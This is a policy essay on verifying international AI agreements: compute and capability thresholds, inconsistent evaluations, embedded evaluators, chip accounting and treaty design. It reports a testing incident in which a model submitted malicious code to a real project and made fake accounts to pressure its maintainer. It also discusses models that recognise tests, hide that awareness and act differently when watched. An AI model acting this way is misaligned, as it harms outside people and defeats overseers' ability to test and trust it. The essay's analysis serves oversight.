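Governments could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But governments would need to know the size of the largest run, and the developer's country may keep it secret. The threshold would also rise each year, while the computation needed to train a model with a given dangerous ability would fall.

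Revenue is easier to check because companies already have audited accounts. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it would work badly in an international agreement because a military laboratory has no revenue, and a well-funded company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act's additional test of how much a company spends on AI would catch more of these cases.

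A threshold based on capability is the most closely tied to the actual danger. A rule could cover any model that completes a specified set of hacking tasks, however its developer trained it. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until someone has tested it, so many developers of harmless models would have to run the tests too. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed a compromise in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Regulators would use training computation as a first filter, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what a developer must do. This still seems the best design, but the filter would have to be set well below 10^26 to catch the models Kaplan describes.

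OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

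Loss falls whether a developer uses more computation or better methods, so a limit based on loss would also cover gains in efficiency. But it would not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies could stop at the same loss and have models with very different abilities. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but thinks a complete system would have to make up for three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

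### Why testers get different results

Two honest laboratories can test the same model and reach different conclusions, for example because they allow it different numbers of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt could report that the model usually fails, while a laboratory that allows ten could report that it usually succeeds.

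Testers may also examine different versions of a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test whether the model's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A foreign regulator that relied on AISI's earlier results would have accepted a test of a slightly different version from the one on sale.

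The test environment affects what testers see. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) described the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A laboratory that ran the same task without internet access could not have observed this behaviour.

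Cheating also distorts scores. AISI built a monitor to detect it, but the monitor may miss some attempts, so its results are only a lower bound on the amount of cheating. If one country's institute removed every suspicious success and another's removed only the obvious cases of cheating, they would publish different scores for the same model.

Testers who agree on what happened can still disagree about the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and the British institute disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Regulators would want to know which it was, because only improved training would make the models safer in ordinary use.

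### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one common safeguard, an AI model reads another's actions and written reasoning, but this works less well if the reasoning leaves out important information.

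Models that suspect they are being tested do not always disclose it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in earlier British tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had not estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

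Under a shared standard, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as possible tests. In the US test, it treats 90% of cases as possible tests, so testers observe misbehaviour in 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95% of cases. The UK test is more realistic, and the model treats only half the cases as possible tests, so testers there observe misbehaviour in 2.75%. If the international limit is 1%, the model passes in the US and fails in the UK. Both results are well below the 5% that customers would experience, and a company free to choose its tester would choose the US one because its model would pass there.

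Governments could ask testers to report how often a model seemed to recognise the test, and to repeat part of the test with that awareness suppressed. They could also treat a failed test as good grounds for restricting a model, but require other evidence to support a pass. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, while one that doesn't may be unable to do so or may be holding back. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), but only people with access to the company can check that evidence.

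### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would provide such access. He calls it the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, because evaluators could examine training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will come from several organisations and get access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have.

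METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran the best public trial of this kind of access. Its evaluators spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, and did about as much work as two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

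METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this figure.

The public record was corrected because the evaluators had access to private information. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic, in the private version, called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),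 the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

However, readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An international agreement could usefully copy these terms, because readers at least know where evidence is missing.

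But the redactions also show why embedded evaluators would be hard to use across borders. If Anthropic will not publish details that could speed up its competitors, it is very unlikely to show them to evaluators from Beijing, and DeepSeek would have the same objection to evaluators from California. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which evaluators could easily remember and take home.

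Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and share only their conclusions, but the other side would need a reason to believe them. METR showed its independence from Anthropic in May, when it publicly said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). A Chinese evaluator would be more convincing in Washington if it could publish a similar criticism of a Chinese company.

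### Audits, reports, chips and inspections

The table compares embedded evaluators with four other ways of checking compliance. Governments have not negotiated seriously over most of these methods, so the last column is an informed guess.

| Method | What it can reveal | Secrets at risk | Whether a rival would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Unreleased models, training methods, private doubts | Nearly all of a developer's research | From its own country, perhaps |
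| **Audits** | Broken promises and missing tests | Internal procedures | Probably, with its own auditors |
| **Incident reports** | Failures that somebody noticed | Security weaknesses | Yes, for incidents that affect both countries |
| **Chip and data-centre accounting** | Amount of computing power and its broad use | Capacity, customers, research priorities | Possibly, for civilian sites |
| **Inspection** | False records and undeclared equipment | Military work, if inspectors can move freely | Only with strict limits and equal access |

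An audit may show that a company skipped a promised test, but it won't reveal a danger nobody thought to test for. Even California needs stronger institutions for evaluating AI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment), and few other governments have as many experts nearby.

Incident reports depend on the honesty of the company or country that files them. Victims provide a partial check. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July breach before OpenAI did. If Chinese and American officials both collected reports from victims, each side could compare those reports with the other's account. But no victim would come forward if an agent escaped inside a laboratory and did no damage elsewhere.

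Chip accounting would show how much computing power a developer has and what it uses it for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a method that companies could use at home:

1. The company logs every task its chips perform, with the time used, the type of chip and who started the task.
2. It sorts the tasks into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, such as serving customers, and estimates how much equipment stands idle.
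3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives an example in which a pacing rule cuts the share of computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. A company could evade such a rule by renting computers elsewhere or by describing capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that wrongly restricts some harmless work to one that lets capabilities research through.

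Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat to be used for verifying a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Even a 6% error could matter, because a company with a million Nvidia H100 chips could hide 60,000 of them. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the hidden chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 48 days.

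Accounting must also extend well beyond the leading laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Kaplan's disclosure makes this harder, because a smaller training run fits in a smaller data centre. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A 2025 draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. At the rate in the example above, 1,000 chips could reach that limit in a month, so inspectors would have to find clusters of that size.

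### How ready international verification is

Governments can monitor some AI development in other countries without those countries' permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) includes satellite images, energy monitoring and intelligence work among the available methods. Satellite images can reveal a very large data centre by its buildings and cooling equipment, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

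Inspectors could check a country's compliance by sampling the chips in its data centres. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then check that each snapshot matches the developer's records of a permitted training run. If a forbidden run used 5% of a data centre's chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. The method fails if the country keeps an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory.

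In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues gave one of the fullest assessments of verification, describing six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in this way, but that many of the technologies still had to be built and tested against determined cheating.

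China might not trust the built-in features in any case. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, and the company denied there were any. Chinese officials would have even more reason to worry about a feature that the United States openly designed to report on them. A monitoring device that engineers from both countries built and could take apart would be easier to accept, though it would take longer to develop.

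Officials could start with the methods that already work, mainly incident reports and audits by each country's own experts. These would be enough for an agreement on testing and reporting, where cheating brings little advantage. The methods are not ready for a limit on the pace of development, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal before anyone caught it.

### Standards are slower than models

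An ISO standard takes about three years to write. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. METR's main estimate implies that Anthropic has since made roughly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in a single year. If that continued, a committee that began work today would finish its standard after almost six years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

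Legal thresholds have changed just as slowly. In January 2027, New York will begin to enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure that comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. California's Department of Technology may advise on redefining the scope of the state's law, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, but the legislature would have to make the change.

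Lawmakers could put the general duty in the law and let a regulator update the technical details. The EU can already raise or lower its compute threshold this way, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise the American one but not lower it. Letting a regulator set the threshold gives companies more chances to lobby for one that suits them, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons.

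The Montreal Protocol offers a model for updating thresholds between countries. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds every member without new ratification. In 1990 they used this procedure to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. An AI treaty could update its thresholds and test methods the same way, although the United States and China would probably each demand a veto.

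Safety institutes could also publish provisional test methods within months and leave ISO to standardise the ones that prove useful. This would be inexpensive, and the institutes' joint exercises have given them practice. But countries outside the network, including China, would have no part in writing the first versions and might refuse to adopt them later. Some rules also stay relevant longer than others. A duty to give evaluators full access to a company's most capable model would still make sense after the details of any particular hacking test had become obsolete.

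Pachocki's common limits would instead make development wait for the safety work. If testers could not yet measure a new danger, laboratories would hold their models below the limit until the testers could. Of these remedies, only this one would slow model development, so it would give standards the most time to catch up. But an international version would depend on the verification methods that are furthest from ready. American companies could start with limits that domestic evaluators can check, while engineers in both countries develop and test the equipment that a wider agreement would need.
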